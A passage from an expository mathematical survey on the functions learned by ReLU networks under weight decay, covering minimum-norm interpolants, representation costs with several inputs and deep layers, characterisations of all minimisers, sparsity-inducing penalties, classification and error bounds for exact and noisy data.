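Making a bump ten times narrower at the same height multiplies its norm by ten. Ongie and colleagues point out that without this increase, the minimum-norm fit would consist of spikes at the data points, and that a norm using fewer than $d+1$ derivatives would have this defect.

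With one input, every linear spline with finitely many knots has finite cost, but with two or more inputs, many piecewise linear functions have infinite cost. One example is the pyramid $\max(0,1-|p|-|q|)$. Its creases have finite length, whereas a unit's crease is an infinite line, and any unit that cancels the unwanted part adds another infinite crease. Networks can approximate the pyramid, but only with a norm that grows without limit. Ongie and colleagues prove that almost every piecewise linear function that is zero outside a bounded region also has infinite cost. They conjectured that a piecewise linear function has finite cost only if a finite two-layer network represents it exactly, and *Representation Costs in Data Science* reports that this is now a theorem. A surface made of triangles usually has creases that end at data points, so its cost is usually infinite.

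### A bound on the units, but no formula

Parhi and Nowak proved in 2020 that finite networks still attain the minimum norm when there are several inputs, and they restate the theorem in *What Kinds of Functions do Deep Neural Networks Learn?* (2021). If $n>d+1$ data points don't contradict each other, some two-layer ReLU network with a skip connection and at most $n-(d+1)$ units fits them exactly with the smallest possible $R_{\text{skip}}$. With one input, this is the earlier bound of $n-2$. The bound for the five points in the plane is two units, and each roof needs only one.

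As with one input, the theorem also covers penalised fits. The version in *Representation Costs in Data Science* assumes that the values of an affine function at the inputs determine it uniquely. This holds almost surely for at least $d+1$ random inputs from a continuous distribution.

For one input, we also have an explicit solution, the connect-the-dots interpolant. The theorem for several inputs gives a sufficient number of creases but not their directions. Finding those directions by training a network of fixed width is a non-convex problem.

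### Data with an exact solution

The simplest solvable case is data on a line in the input space. Let $x_i=t_iu$, where $u$ has length 1. Along this line, a unit with $\|w\|=1$ changes the slope by $|v||w\cdot u|$, which is at most $|v|$. The norm of any interpolant is therefore at least that of the connect-the-dots interpolant $s$ of the points $(t_i,y_i)$. The function $s(u\cdot x)$ attains this bound, so it is a minimum-norm interpolant.

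Denoising gives richer examples. A denoiser takes a noisy vector and returns a clean one, so it has as many outputs as inputs, and the output weight of each unit is a vector too. Suppose the training data contain two clean points, $a$ and $c$, at distance $D$, and the network must map everything within distance $\rho<D/2$ of a clean point to that point. With $u$ as the direction from $a$ to $c$, one minimum-norm solution is

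$$f(x)=a+\varphi\big(u\cdot(x-a)\big)\,u,$$

where $\varphi$ is 0 up to $\rho$, rises in a straight line to $D$ at $D-\rho$, and stays there. On the line through the two points, every solution has to rise by $D$ over a gap of $D-2\rho$ and be flat on both sides, which costs at least $2D/(D-2\rho)$. This network attains that. For $D=10$ and $\rho=1$, the cost is 2.5. It removes all noise perpendicular to the line, and maps every input, however far away, to a point between $a$ and $c$.

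In *How do Minimum-Norm Shallow Denoisers Look in Function Space?* (2023), Zeno, Ongie and colleagues derived such solutions for more general data: points in a low-dimensional subspace, on several rays, or at the corners of certain simplices. The solutions are sums of piecewise linear functions that each vary in one direction, along the edges or faces that connect the training points. These are the closest known analogues of connect-the-dots interpolation for several inputs, but they depend on the special geometry of the data. For one input, Zeno and colleagues also proved that the minimum-norm denoiser generalises better at low noise than the denoiser that would be optimal if the training points were the only possible clean signals.

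### Deep networks side by side

For deeper networks, let $L$ be the number of layers of weights, so that the networks so far have $L=2$. Savarese and colleagues studied an architecture in which many separate deep networks run in parallel and a last layer adds up their outputs. They measured the average over layers of the sum of squared weights. We can scale the weights in each layer of a sub-network to length 1 and collect all the scale factors in its output weight $\alpha_i$. By the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means, now with $L$ factors instead of two, the smallest possible penalty is

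$$\sum_i|\alpha_i|^{2/L}.$$

For $L=2$, the penalty is again the sum of absolute values. For $L=4$, it is a sum of square roots, as for cubic units under ordinary weight decay, so splitting a sub-network raises the penalty. With $n$ data points and $L\ge3$, every optimal solution therefore has at most $n$ active sub-networks. For $L=2$, we only know that some optimal solution does. As $L$ grows, the penalty approaches the number of active sub-networks.

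This theorem has little bearing on splines, because the sub-networks have no biases. With one input, the function computed by a bias-free ReLU network can bend only at zero. Savarese and colleagues also trained ordinary deep networks with biases on their ten-point example, using two, three and four hidden layers of 100 units each. They found that all of these networks learned functions with the smallest two-layer representation cost, but they call this result anecdotal.

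### Composed function spaces

Parhi and Nowak extend their theorem to deep networks by composing functions. They fix the number of stages and the number of outputs of each, and require every stage to be a function with finite Radon-domain cost. The penalty is the sum of these costs plus a term for the affine parts of the stages. They prove that some minimiser is a deep ReLU network with skip connections, in which stage $\ell$ has $d_\ell$ outputs and at most $nd_\ell$ hidden units.

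The proof takes any optimal composition and records where each stage sends the $n$ data points. Each stage must then be a minimum-norm fit of its recorded inputs and outputs, since a fit with a smaller norm would lower the total. By the theorem for two layers, we can then replace each stage with a finite network. The two-layer description therefore holds for each stage, but the intermediate points are part of the solution, and the theorem does not determine where they lie.

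The penalty also depends on which stages are chosen, because different sequences of stages can compose to the same function but have different penalties. It resembles weight decay, but it isn't the sum of squared weights of a standard network.

### Ordinary weight decay in a deep network

*Representation Costs in Data Science* studies the standard case of a fully connected ReLU network with unpenalised biases and no skip connection. Let $R_L(f)$ be the smallest sum of squared weights, averaged over layers, needed to represent $f$, again in the limit over approximations. The paper proves that, for any number of inputs and outputs, data fitting with $R_L$ as the penalty has a solution that is a finite network with hidden layers of width at most $n^2$. Whether a minimiser exists had been an open question.

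Multiplying a function by $c$ multiplies its cost by $|c|^{2/L}$, so only the power $R_L^{L/2}$ scales like a norm. But this power isn't a norm when $L>2$ and there are at least two inputs and two outputs, because averaging two functions can raise the cost. For example, $(\max(0,p),0)$ and $(0,\max(0,q))$ each have a cost of 1. Their average has a cost of $2\cdot(\tfrac12)^{2/L}$, which is 1 for two layers but about 1.26 for three. Weight decay in a deep network favours functions whose outputs depend on few input directions, and an average of two such functions may depend on more.

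Adding layers can also give more functions a finite representation cost. The pyramid has infinite cost with two layers but finite cost with three, because the first hidden layer can compute $1-|p|-|q|$ and the second can replace its negative values with zero. According to results collected in the same paper, three layers of weights can represent every piecewise linear function of up to 11 inputs with finitely many pieces, so interpolation by triangles always has finite cost with three layers. This does not show that it has the smallest cost, and it is unknown whether each further layer adds functions of finite cost.

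### How much depth changes with one input

The spline picture holds much better for one input. *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* constructs a true norm for deep networks. The construction starts from affine functions with bounded weights. Each further layer applies the activation function to functions of norm at most 1 and combines the results with output weights whose absolute values add up to at most 1. The paper proves that for ReLU networks with one input, extra layers enlarge the set of functions with norm at most 1 by no more than a constant factor, whatever the depth. It follows that a deep network with several inputs and bounded norm can't oscillate rapidly along any straight line.

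This norm is not weight decay, but $R_L^{L/2}$ bounds it from above if we also penalise the first layer's biases. For ordinary weight decay with free biases, a direct argument gives an explicit constant. Let $V(f)$ be the slope variation plus the absolute values of the slopes at the two ends. Applying a ReLU to a function never increases $V$. It removes the stretches where the function is negative, and along each of these the slope has to turn from falling to rising, which uses up at least as much variation as the two new corners add. Adding functions adds their values of $V$ at most, and the first layer starts with $V(wx+b)=2|w|$. With $\|W_\ell\|$ as the square root of the sum of squared weights in layer $\ell$, we get

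$$V(f)\;\le\;2\,\|W_1\|\,\|W_2\|\cdots\|W_L\| ,$$

and therefore $V(f)\le 2R_L(f)^{L/2}$.

Let $C$ be the smallest two-layer weight norm that fits the data. A deeper network can compute the same fit, add a large unpenalised bias to keep it positive at the data, pass it through the remaining layers and subtract the bias at the end. This gives an interpolant with $R_L^{L/2}\le C$. A minimum-norm interpolant with any number of layers therefore has slope variation of at most $2C$. For the five points in the introduction, $C=4$, so this limit is 8. The spiked function $g$ has slope variation 80, so it can't be a minimum-norm interpolant at any depth. The bound doesn't show that the connect-the-dots interpolant is optimal, and in deep networks other functions within this limit could have a smaller norm.

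With a positive penalty $\lambda$, the size of the cost matters as well as the ranking. Folding the interval $[0,1]$ in half ten times with the map $x\mapsto1-|2x-1|$ produces a sawtooth with 1,023 corners and a slope variation of about 2.1 million, which is also its representation cost with two layers. A network with 11 layers and two units in each hidden layer can produce the same sawtooth with $\|W_1\|\cdots\|W_{11}\|=4^{10}$. Balancing the layers gives a cost of $4^{20/11}\approx12.4$. *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* attributes many of the known advantages of depth for rapidly oscillating functions to this compounding of scale factors across layers rather than to the repeated use of the activation function.

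As depth goes to infinity, the cost $R_L$ of every non-constant piecewise linear function of one input on a bounded interval approaches 1. With more inputs and outputs, *Representation Costs in Data Science* shows that the limiting cost is at least the largest number of independent directions in which the output can vary near a point. For piecewise linear functions, earlier work shows that it is at most the smallest number of intermediate values through which the function can be computed. The cost of a very deep network therefore depends mainly on the function's dimension in this sense, and very little on how sharply the function bends.

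## From 2021: the many functions that share the minimum norm

The connect-the-dots interpolant is only one of the functions that attain the minimum norm, so the two networks of Savarese and colleagues could both reach that norm and still differ. There are often infinitely many such functions, and for two-layer networks with one input and a skip connection, we can find all of them by hand.

### All the minimisers

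In 2021, Hanin described the functions that share the minimum norm. Debarre and colleagues had given an equivalent description a year earlier, for functions that minimise slope variation. As before, let $m_i$ be the slope of the line connecting the data points at $x_i$ and $x_{i+1}$. The slope change at $x_i$ is $m_i - m_{i-1}$, and the procedure starts from the signs of these changes.

1. Up to the second data point, and from the second-to-last one onwards, follow the connect-the-dots interpolant.
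2. If the slope change at a data point is zero, the point lies on a straight line with its two neighbours. Follow that line from one neighbour to the other.
3. Between neighbouring data points whose slope changes have opposite signs, draw a straight line.
4. In every remaining interval, the slope changes at the two ends have the same sign. If they are positive, draw any convex curve between the two points, and if they are negative, any concave one. The curve must not cross the continuations of the connecting lines on either side. Where two such intervals meet, the function must bend in the same direction as the curves.

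In the five-point example, (0, 0), (1, 0), (2, 1), (3, 3) and (4, 3), the slope changes are $+1$, $+1$ and $-2$. Step 1 fixes the function up to $x=1$ and from $x=3$ onwards, and step 3 fixes it between 2 and 3. Between 1 and 2, the slope may rise from 0 to 2 in any way that takes the function from (1, 0) to (2, 1). The graph must therefore stay inside the triangle with corners (1, 0), (1.5, 0) and (2, 1), so a minimum-norm interpolant can predict any value from 0 to 0.5 at $x = 1.5$. Hanin considers finite networks, so his curves consist of finitely many straight pieces. Debarre and colleagues also allow smooth curves such as $(x-1)^2$.

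The minimiser is unique exactly when no two neighbouring slope changes have the same sign. This holds for data that zigzag at every point, but for data from a parabola, minimisers can differ on every interval except the first and the last. Still, no minimiser is steeper than the steepest connecting line, and Hanin uses this to derive an error bound.

Hanin also cites a 2020 theorem by Blanc and colleagues about gradient descent on randomly chosen examples, with random noise added to the labels. The noise acts like a penalty on the network. Apart from a technicality about the derivative of the ReLU, the interpolants that minimise this penalty are the same functions that have the minimum norm.

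### Why other bends raise the norm

Debarre and colleagues prove their description with an auxiliary function $\eta$, which they call a dual certificate. For the five points, $\eta$ is 1 at $x=1$ and $x=2$, $-1$ at $x=3$, and 0 at $x=0$, at $x=4$ and outside the data. Between these points it is a straight line. Its own slope changes at the five inputs are $1, -1, -2, 3$ and $-1$. Integrating by parts twice therefore gives, for every interpolant $f$,

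$$\int \eta(x) f''(x)\,dx = f(0) - f(1) - 2f(2) + 3f(3) - f(4) = 4 .$$

Since $\eta$ stays between $-1$ and $1$, this integral can't exceed the slope variation of $f$, which must therefore be at least 4. The integral equals the slope variation only if every upward bend of $f$ is where $\eta = 1$ and every downward bend is where $\eta = -1$. So $f$ can bend upwards anywhere between 1 and 2, but downwards only at 3.

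For other data, $\eta$ takes the sign of the slope change at each interior data point. Between neighbouring points with opposite signs, $\eta$ lies strictly between $-1$ and $1$, so the function cannot bend there. If the signs are equal, $\eta$ stays at $1$ or $-1$ between the points, and the function can bend any number of times in that direction. Hanin's proof is more direct. If the slope of a function rises and then falls again between two data points, he replaces that stretch with a straight line and checks that the slope variation decreases.

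### The minimisers with the fewest knots

Where neighbouring slope changes have the same sign, we can also merge them. Suppose the connect-the-dots interpolant has slope changes $a$ and $b$ at $x_m$ and $x_{m+1}$. Debarre and colleagues replace them with a single change of $a+b$ at the weighted average position

$$\frac{a\,x_m + b\,x_{m+1}}{a+b}.$$

The function changes only between the two data points, and its slope variation stays the same. In the example, the two slope changes of $+1$ merge into one of $+2$ at $x=1.5$, which gives the earlier minimiser with two knots.

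A run of $r$ consecutive data points with slope changes of the same sign needs $r/2$ knots, rounded up. Boursier and Flammarion show that no interpolant has fewer, whatever its norm. Three consecutive data points that bend upwards require an upward knot between the outer two, and in a run of length $r$ we can choose $r/2$ such triples, rounded up, whose spans do not overlap. So at least one minimum-norm interpolant has as few knots as any interpolant of the data.

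If a run has odd length of three or more, the sparsest minimiser is not unique either. Suppose the last of our five outputs is 6 instead of 3, so that the connecting slopes are 0, 1, 2 and 3. Two knots are now enough for the three slope changes of $+1$. The function starts with slope 0, passes through (2, 1) with any slope $u$ between 1 and 2, and ends with slope 3. As $u$ increases from 1 to 2, the first knot moves from 1 to 1.5 and the second from 2.5 to 3.

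Debarre and colleagues turn this into an algorithm that finds a sparsest minimiser in at most two passes through the data. For noisy data, they first compute the fitted values of the penalised problem and then merge the knots of the spline that joins those values. For each $\lambda$, an analyst can then compare the number of knots the function needs with how well it fits the data.

### Penalising the biases

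A small change in the penalty is enough to single out one function. Boursier and Flammarion include the biases in the norm, which becomes $\tfrac12\sum_k (v_k^2+w_k^2+b_k^2)$. By the usual rescaling argument, a unit then contributes at least $|v|\sqrt{w^2+b^2}$. Its knot is at $p=-b/w$ and its slope change is $\delta = v|w|$, so this equals

$$|\delta|\sqrt{1+p^2}.$$

The representation cost of a function is its weighted slope variation, $\int\sqrt{1+x^2}\,|f''(x)|\,dx$. A bend of a given size now adds more to this cost the further it is from zero, which breaks the ties among the minimisers for the original five points.

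| Shape between $x=1$ and $x=2$ | Prediction at 1.5 | Slope variation | Cost with biases |
|---|---|---|---|
| straight line (connect-the-dots) | 0.5 | 4 | 9.975 |
| slopes 0.5 and 1.5, meeting at 1.5 | 0.25 | 4 | 9.952 |
| the curve $(x-1)^2$ | 0.25 | 4 | 9.945 |
| one knot, at 1.5 | 0 | 4 | 9.930 |

The single knot wins because of Jensen's inequality. All four functions have a total slope change of 2 between $x=1$ and $x=2$. They also have the same average bend position. To the right of $x=2$, each of them follows

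$$\int_1^2 (x-t) f''(t)\,dt = 2x - \int_1^2 t f''(t)\,dt ,$$

until the next bend at 3, and this has to be the line $2x-3$. The last integral is therefore 3, and the average position, weighted by slope change, is $3/2$. The weight $\sqrt{1+t^2}$ is a strictly convex function of $t$. By Jensen's inequality, its average over the bends is at least its value at the average position, with equality only if all the bending happens there. The cost of this stretch is thus at least $2\sqrt{1+1.5^2}\approx3.606$. The bend at $x=3$ adds $2\sqrt{10}\approx6.325$ in every case.

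This comparison covers only functions that already have the smallest slope variation. Joshi and colleagues note that the minimiser with penalised biases is always one of the minimisers with unpenalised biases, so the new penalty never favours a function with more slope variation because its knots are closer to zero. Boursier and Flammarion prove that the minimiser with penalised biases is unique for every dataset. It has at most one knot between neighbouring data points, so they find it by using dynamic programming to choose one slope at each data point.

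Including the biases in the norm makes the answer depend on where we put the zero of the $x$-axis. Take the convex data with last output 6. Among the two-knot functions with middle slope $u$, the norm with biases is smallest at $u=1.9$. If we measure the inputs from 2 instead, so that they run from $-2$ to 2, the best slope is $u=1.5$. The prediction halfway between the second and third data points rises from 0.05 to 0.25, although the data have only been shifted. Boursier and Flammarion remark that this dependence is not necessarily a drawback, but for most data the origin is a convention.

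### When penalised biases give the fewest knots

Boursier and Flammarion prove that their minimiser is a sparsest interpolant if the connect-the-dots interpolant is not strictly convex or strictly concave across six or more consecutive data points. With six such points the result can fail, for example when the inputs are $\pm0.5$, $\pm1.5$ and $\pm2.5$ and the outputs are 0, 1 and 3 respectively.

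| Fit | Knots | Slope variation | Cost with biases |
|---|---|---|---|
| connect-the-dots | $\pm0.5,\ \pm1.5$ | 4 | 5.842 |
| fewest knots | $\pm1$ | 4 | 5.657 |
| minimiser with biases | $0,\ \pm\tfrac43$ | 4 | 5.600 |

The third knot lowers the penalty because it sits at zero, where the weight $\sqrt{1+x^2}$ is smallest. Boursier and Flammarion give an exact condition for six points, but find no simple one for longer stretches. They report that for random data with a convex stretch of 35 points, the minimiser is rarely among the sparsest interpolants. It can apparently have close to 34 knots, although 17 would be enough. So the penalty on the biases always makes the solution unique, but it guarantees the fewest knots only for data that switch between convex and concave often enough, which densely sampled data from a smooth curve do not.

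They also trained networks with 200 hidden units on a small dataset, with $\lambda = 10^{-3}$ and no skip connection. With penalised biases, the trained function had two knots, the smallest number that can fit the data. Without the penalty on the biases, the knots were scattered, and the function was almost smooth near $x=-0.5$ and had an extra knot at $x=0$. Adding a skip connection gave similar results. When the initial weights were small, however, both versions gave sparse functions, which Boursier and Flammarion attribute to an effect that training itself has on the biases.

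A function with few knots does not necessarily predict better. Boursier and Flammarion say it is unclear whether sparsity helps generalisation, because the known bounds usually depend on the norm rather than the number of units. The minimiser uses fewer knots by overshooting the connect-the-dots interpolant in convex and concave stretches, and with noisy data this produces the spikes that Joshi and colleagues study.

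### Powers below one

Another way to break the ties is to make one large bend cheaper than two small ones. Nakhleh and Nowak (2025), in *Global Minimizers of ℓ^p-Regularized Objectives Yield the Sparsest ReLU Neural Networks*, penalise

$$\sum_k |v_kw_k|^p \qquad\text{with } 0<p<1 .$$

For a linear spline this is the sum of its slope changes, each raised to the power $p$. With $p=\tfrac12$, the penalty is $2\sqrt2\approx2.83$ for the two-knot function through the original five points and $2+\sqrt2\approx3.41$ for the connect-the-dots interpolant. As with cubic units under ordinary weight decay, splitting a bend raises the penalty, so a smooth curve has an infinite penalty. Penalising $|v|+|w|$ for each unit instead of the squares gives $p=\tfrac12$.

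Minimising the number of knots alone is not a safe criterion, because a knot counts the same however large its slope change. Some interpolants with the fewest knots have arbitrarily large slope changes. Using a power $p$ between 0 and 1 avoids this problem. Nakhleh and Nowak prove that, for every such $p$, each minimiser is also a minimum-norm interpolant in the ordinary sense and has at most $n-2$ knots. For small enough $p$, it also has the fewest knots possible.

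The proof uses the function's slopes at the data points inside a run. Each of these slopes lies between two neighbouring connecting slopes, and the penalty is a strictly concave function of them. A strictly concave function on a box attains its minimum only at corners, so each slope must equal one of its two extreme values. This leaves finitely many candidates, and for all but finitely many $p$ only one list of slope changes is optimal. Two functions can still share that list. For the convex data with last output 6, the candidates $u=1$ and $u=2$ both have slope changes of sizes 1 and 2, so they tie at every $p$.

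How small $p$ must be to give a sparsest interpolant depends on the data. If no more than two consecutive slope changes share a sign, every $p$ below 1 works. For six equally spaced points with slope changes of 1, 10, 10 and 1, $p$ must be below about 0.44. Merging the slope changes in pairs gives two knots, each with a slope change of 11. Merging only the middle two gives three knots, with slope changes of 1, 20 and 1. At $p=0.5$ the function with three knots has the smaller penalty, 6.47 against 6.63. At $p=0.4$ the function with two knots has the smaller penalty, 5.22 against 5.31.

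For networks with several inputs, Nakhleh and Nowak apply the power to every hidden weight and bias, multiplied by the unit's output weight. They again find a threshold below which every minimiser has the fewest nonzero hidden weights and biases of any interpolating network. They do not know whether these minimisers also have the smallest ordinary norm, or how to compute the threshold efficiently. Their theorems are about global minima, and training may stop at a worse solution. In their experiments with $p = 0.4$, $0.7$ and $1$, all the penalised networks became sparse much earlier in training than networks with ordinary weight decay. On one-input data, the network with $p = 0.4$ reached the minimum number of knots.

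### Several outputs

All of these penalties are larger for the connect-the-dots interpolant than for functions with fewer knots. The interpolant becomes the natural solution when a network has several outputs that share the same hidden units. Each hidden unit then has a separate weight for each output, so each bend is a vector of slope changes. The bend adds the length of that vector to the minimum norm.

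*The Effects of Multi-Task Learning on ReLU Neural Network Functions* (Nakhleh, Shenouda and Nowak, 2024) proves that connecting the dots in every output always attains the minimum norm. Other minimisers exist only if the slope-change vectors at two neighbouring data points are both nonzero and point in the same direction. With one output, this means that the two slope changes have the same sign. With two or more outputs and data drawn at random from a continuous distribution, this alignment has probability zero.

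We can see why by splitting each bend between the two neighbouring data points, as with locally adaptive splines. The two new bends are parallel, and their lengths add up to that of the old one. At each data point, the new bend adds as a vector to any already there. By the triangle inequality, the length of the sum is at most the sum of the lengths, with equality only if all the bends there point the same way.

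Suppose the five-point dataset has a second output with values 0, 0, 1, 1 and 1. The slope-change vectors are now $(1,1)$ at $x=1$, $(1,-1)$ at $x=2$ and $(-2,0)$ at $x=3$. Joining the dots in both outputs gives a total norm of $2\sqrt2+2\approx4.83$. If the first output used its single knot at 1.5 instead, the network would need separate bends at 1, 1.5, 2 and 3, and the total would be 6. The second output has to bend at 1 and 2 anyway, so sharing these bends gives a smaller total than adding a new one. This holds even if the two outputs are unrelated.

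The result means that, within the range of the data, each output agrees with the interpolant of the kernel method described earlier, which penalises the squared slope. A network trained on only one of these outputs need not agree with that interpolant. For networks with several inputs, experiments and a partial analysis by Nakhleh and colleagues suggest that, when there are many outputs, each one approximately solves a kernel problem. This kernel depends on the hidden units that the network has learned for all the outputs together.

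### Classification

In classification, the labels are $+1$ and $-1$, and the network only has to satisfy $y_i f(x_i)\ge1$ at every data point, which puts it on the correct side by a fixed margin. Drabik and colleagues described all the minimum-norm classifiers in September 2026. They divide the data into segments, which are stretches of consecutive inputs with the same label, and assume that the label switches at least three times. They also assume that zero lies to the right of the first two segments and to the left of the last two, but this matters only when the biases are penalised.

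With unpenalised biases, the minimisers are exactly the linear splines that meet two conditions. First, at every label switch, the function takes the values $+1$ and $-1$ at the two inputs next to the switch and is straight between them. Second, all its knots lie in segments other than the first and last, and the function bends upwards at knots in segments with label $-1$ and downwards at knots in segments with label $+1$.

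For example, let the label be $+1$ at $-4$, $-1$ at $-3$, $-2$ and $-1$, $+1$ at $1$, $2$ and $3$, and $-1$ at $4$. The straight lines across the three switches have slopes $-2$, $1$ and $-2$. Between $-3$ and $-1$, the slope has to rise from $-2$ to $1$, in one bend or many, so the output at $-2$ can be anything from $-2$ to $-1$. Between $1$ and $3$, the slope has to fall from $1$ to $-2$, again in one bend or many. Every such function has slope variation $3+3=6$.

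Penalising the biases again leaves a single function, here with one knot in each segment between the first and the last. This proves a conjecture of Boursier and Flammarion, who had shown that minimisers have the fewest possible knots but not that there is only one minimiser. In the example, the knots are at $-\tfrac73$ and $\tfrac73$, where the lines across neighbouring switches meet. Unlike in regression, the length of a convex stretch doesn't matter. The inputs inside a segment only set a limit that this function never violates, so it can bend at one point however many inputs the segment contains. Jensen's inequality therefore applies to the segment as a whole.

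A skip connection leaves all these functions unchanged but makes them easier to find in training. The unique classifier equals $+1$ or $-1$ only at the training inputs next to a label switch, which are $-4$, $-3$, $-1$, $1$, $3$ and $4$ in the example. Anyone who can evaluate the trained function can therefore recover these inputs exactly, which matters for privacy.

In practice, people train classifiers by minimising a loss plus a small penalty instead of imposing exact constraints. Drabik and colleagues study the logistic loss, $\log(1+e^{-y f(x)})$ averaged over the data. This loss keeps falling as the outputs move further to the correct side, so the outputs grow without bound as the penalty weight $\lambda$ goes to zero. To obtain a limit, they divide the function by its margin, the smallest value of $y_i f(x_i)$.

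Most of the minimum-norm classifiers with unpenalised biases can't be reached this way. If two knots in the same segment have a training input between them, we can push the function further to the correct side at that input without increasing the norm, which lowers the logistic loss. So in the limit, all the knots of a segment must lie between the same two neighbouring inputs. In the example, the knots on the left must lie between $-3$ and $-2$, so the output at $-2$ must be $-2$. The classifier that stays flat at $-1$ from $-3$ to $-1$ has the same minimum norm, but no sequence of penalised solutions approaches it.

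Regression with squared error has no such gap. Its loss depends only on the fitted values, and a weak enough penalty changes these so little that every nonzero slope change keeps its sign. All the curves that Hanin's procedure allows remain possible in the limit, so making the penalty smaller does not break the ties.

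## From 2021: how well minimum-norm interpolants predict, with exact and with noisy data

All minimum-norm interpolants predict well when the data are exact. If the data are noisy, none of them converges to the true function, and some have a squared error that grows without limit as the amount of data increases.

### Exact data

Suppose the outputs are exact values $y_i = f_*(x_i)$ of an unknown target function $f_*$ that is Lipschitz with constant $L$, meaning that $|f_*(x)-f_*(x')| \le L|x-x'|$ for all $x$ and $x'$. Hanin bounds the error of every minimum-norm interpolant $f$ given by a one-input network with a skip connection.

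The proof first shows that the slope of $f$ never exceeds $L$ in absolute value. Each connecting slope $m_i$ is a change in $f_*$ divided by the distance over which it happens, so $|m_i|\le L$. Between two neighbouring data points, $f$ is either straight, with slope $m_i$, or bends in one direction without crossing the continuations of the lines on either side, with its slope staying between $m_{i-1}$ and $m_{i+1}$. Beyond the data, $f$ continues the first and last connecting lines.

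Now take any $x$ and let $x'$ be the nearest data point. The two functions agree at $x'$, so

$$|f(x)-f_*(x)| \le |f(x)-f(x')| + |f_*(x')-f_*(x)| \le 2L\,|x-x'| .$$

If the inputs are $1/n, 2/n, \dots, 1$, no point of $[0,1]$ is further than $1/n$ from the data, so the error is at most $2L/n$. For inputs drawn at random from $[0,1]$, the largest gap is typically about $\log(n)/n$, so Hanin's bound becomes a constant times $L\log(n)/n$.

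No method can improve on $2L/n$ by more than a factor of two. Two targets that are zero from $1/n$ onwards and have slopes $L$ and $-L$ to the left of it produce the same data but differ by $2L/n$ at $x=0$, so any prediction there is wrong by at least $L/n$ for one of them. Copying the output of the nearest data point achieves this bound. If we know only that the target is Lipschitz, a minimum-norm network therefore has no advantage over this much simpler rule.

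Minimum-norm interpolants have a smaller error bound when the target is smoother. Suppose that $|f_*''|\le M$ and that neighbouring inputs are a distance $\ell$ apart. The connect-the-dots interpolant then differs from the target by at most $M\ell^2/8$ between data points. The slopes of neighbouring connecting lines differ by at most $M\ell$, so the other minimisers can only lie within a triangle of height at most $M\ell^2/2$. Every minimum-norm interpolant is therefore within $\tfrac58M\ell^2$ of the target. For one period of $\sin(2\pi x)$ and 100 equally spaced inputs, this bound is about 0.0025, while the Lipschitz bound is 0.126.

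The choice of minimiser makes a modest difference to the error. If the target is a parabola and a minimiser has a single knot halfway between two data points, its largest error on that gap is three times that of the connect-the-dots interpolant, but both errors shrink like $\ell^2$.

### Targets with finite norm

For a target with corners, the natural assumption is a bound on its slope variation $V$. Let $u=f_*-f$ be the difference between the target and a minimum-norm interpolant. It has slope variation of at most $2V$, because $f$ has no more slope variation than $f_*$. It is also zero at every data point. To reach a height $H$ inside a gap of length $\ell$ and return to zero, it has to rise and fall with average slopes that differ by at least $4H/\ell$. If $V_i$ is the slope variation of $u$ inside gap $i$, then $|u|\le V_i\ell/4$ there. We can now add up the squared errors over all gaps,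 with $\ell$ as the length of the longest:

$$\left(\int u^2\,dx\right)^{1/2} \le \left(\sum_i \frac{V_i^2\,\ell^3}{16}\right)^{1/2} \le \tfrac12\,V\,\ell^{3/2} .$$

Li, Shi and Zhou (2026), in *Minimum-Norm Interpolation in Weighted Variation Spaces*, prove a bound of this kind for several inputs. Their inputs lie in the unit ball in $d$ dimensions, and their hidden units have the form $\max(0,\,\xi\cdot x-t)^s$, where $\xi$ has length 1 and $s$ is a positive integer. The ReLU is the case $s=1$. An output weight $a$ on such a unit costs

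$$(1-t)^{(d+2s)/4}\,|a| .$$

Units with $t$ close to 1 are active only on a small cap at the edge of the ball, and this weighting gives them a small penalty. The norm $\|f\|$ of a function is the smallest total penalty among all ways of representing it with units, with infinitely many units allowed.

Let $h$ be the largest distance from any point of the ball to the nearest data point. Li and colleagues prove that, once $h$ is small enough, every minimum-norm interpolant $g$ of exact data from a target $f$ satisfies

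$$\left(\int (f-g)^2\,dx\right)^{1/2} \le C\,h^{(2s+1)/4}\,\|f\| ,$$

where $C$ depends only on $d$ and $s$. They divide the ball into cells of size about $h$ and reconstruct a function on each cell by fitting a polynomial to nearby data values. A hidden unit is itself a polynomial on each side of its crease, so this reconstruction can fail only in cells near the crease. Counting those cells bounds the error for one unit, and adding up the units bounds it for a whole function. The difference $f-g$ is zero at all the data points, so its reconstruction is zero, and its norm is at most $2\|f\|$.

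The same argument covers interpolants that don't quite reach the minimum norm. Their error shrinks at the same rate if their norm is at most a fixed multiple of $\|f\|$. This matters because training may stop slightly above the minimum.

The exponent is the same for any number of inputs, but reaching a given $h$ takes more data when there are more inputs. For ReLU units, halving the bound requires reducing $h$ by a factor of about 2.5. That takes about 2.5 times as many data points with one input and about 10,000 times as many with ten.

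For one input and $s=1$, the rate is $h^{3/4}$, much slower than the $\ell^{3/2}$ for bounded slope variation. A small ramp at the boundary explains the difference. Let the inputs lie between $-1$ and $1$, and suppose that no data point is within $\delta$ of the right end. The target

$$a\,\max(0,\;x-(1-\delta))$$

is zero at every data point, so the minimum-norm interpolant is the zero function and misses the ramp completely. The root of the integrated squared error is $a\,\delta^{3/2}/\sqrt3$. Without the weighting, a ramp of cost 1 has $a=1$, and the error is of order $\delta^{3/2}$. With the weighting, the cost is $\delta^{3/4}a$, so the same budget allows $a=\delta^{-3/4}$ and an error of order $\delta^{3/4}$. At $\delta=0.01$, the two errors are about 0.0006 and 0.018.

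Li and colleagues use the same construction to show that their rate is the best possible in any number of dimensions, as long as every data point is at least a fixed multiple of $h$ from the boundary. The slower rate applies to a larger class of targets. For example, a function with a slope change of $1/j$ at $1-2^{-j}$ for every $j=1,2,3,\dots$ has infinite slope variation but finite weighted norm.

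### Noise that more data cannot average away

Now suppose that $y_i=f_*(x_i)+\varepsilon_i$, where the errors $\varepsilon_i$ are independent with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. Even $f_*$ itself has a mean squared error of $\sigma^2$ on new observations. The excess error of a fitted function $f$ is the average of $(f-f_*)^2$, the amount by which its mean squared error exceeds $\sigma^2$.

Joshi and colleagues use a classification of interpolants that Mallinar and colleagues proposed in 2022. Overfitting is benign if the excess error goes to zero as the sample grows, tempered if it settles at a finite level above zero, and catastrophic if it grows without limit. Predicting with the label of the nearest data point is a classic tempered method. The prediction contains that label's noise, so the excess error is about $\sigma^2$ however large the sample is.

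The connect-the-dots interpolant does slightly better. At a fraction $u$ of the way from one data point to the next, its error due to noise is $(1-u)\varepsilon_i+u\varepsilon_{i+1}$. The average squared error over a gap is therefore

$$\sigma^2\int_0^1\left((1-u)^2+u^2\right)du = \tfrac23\,\sigma^2 .$$

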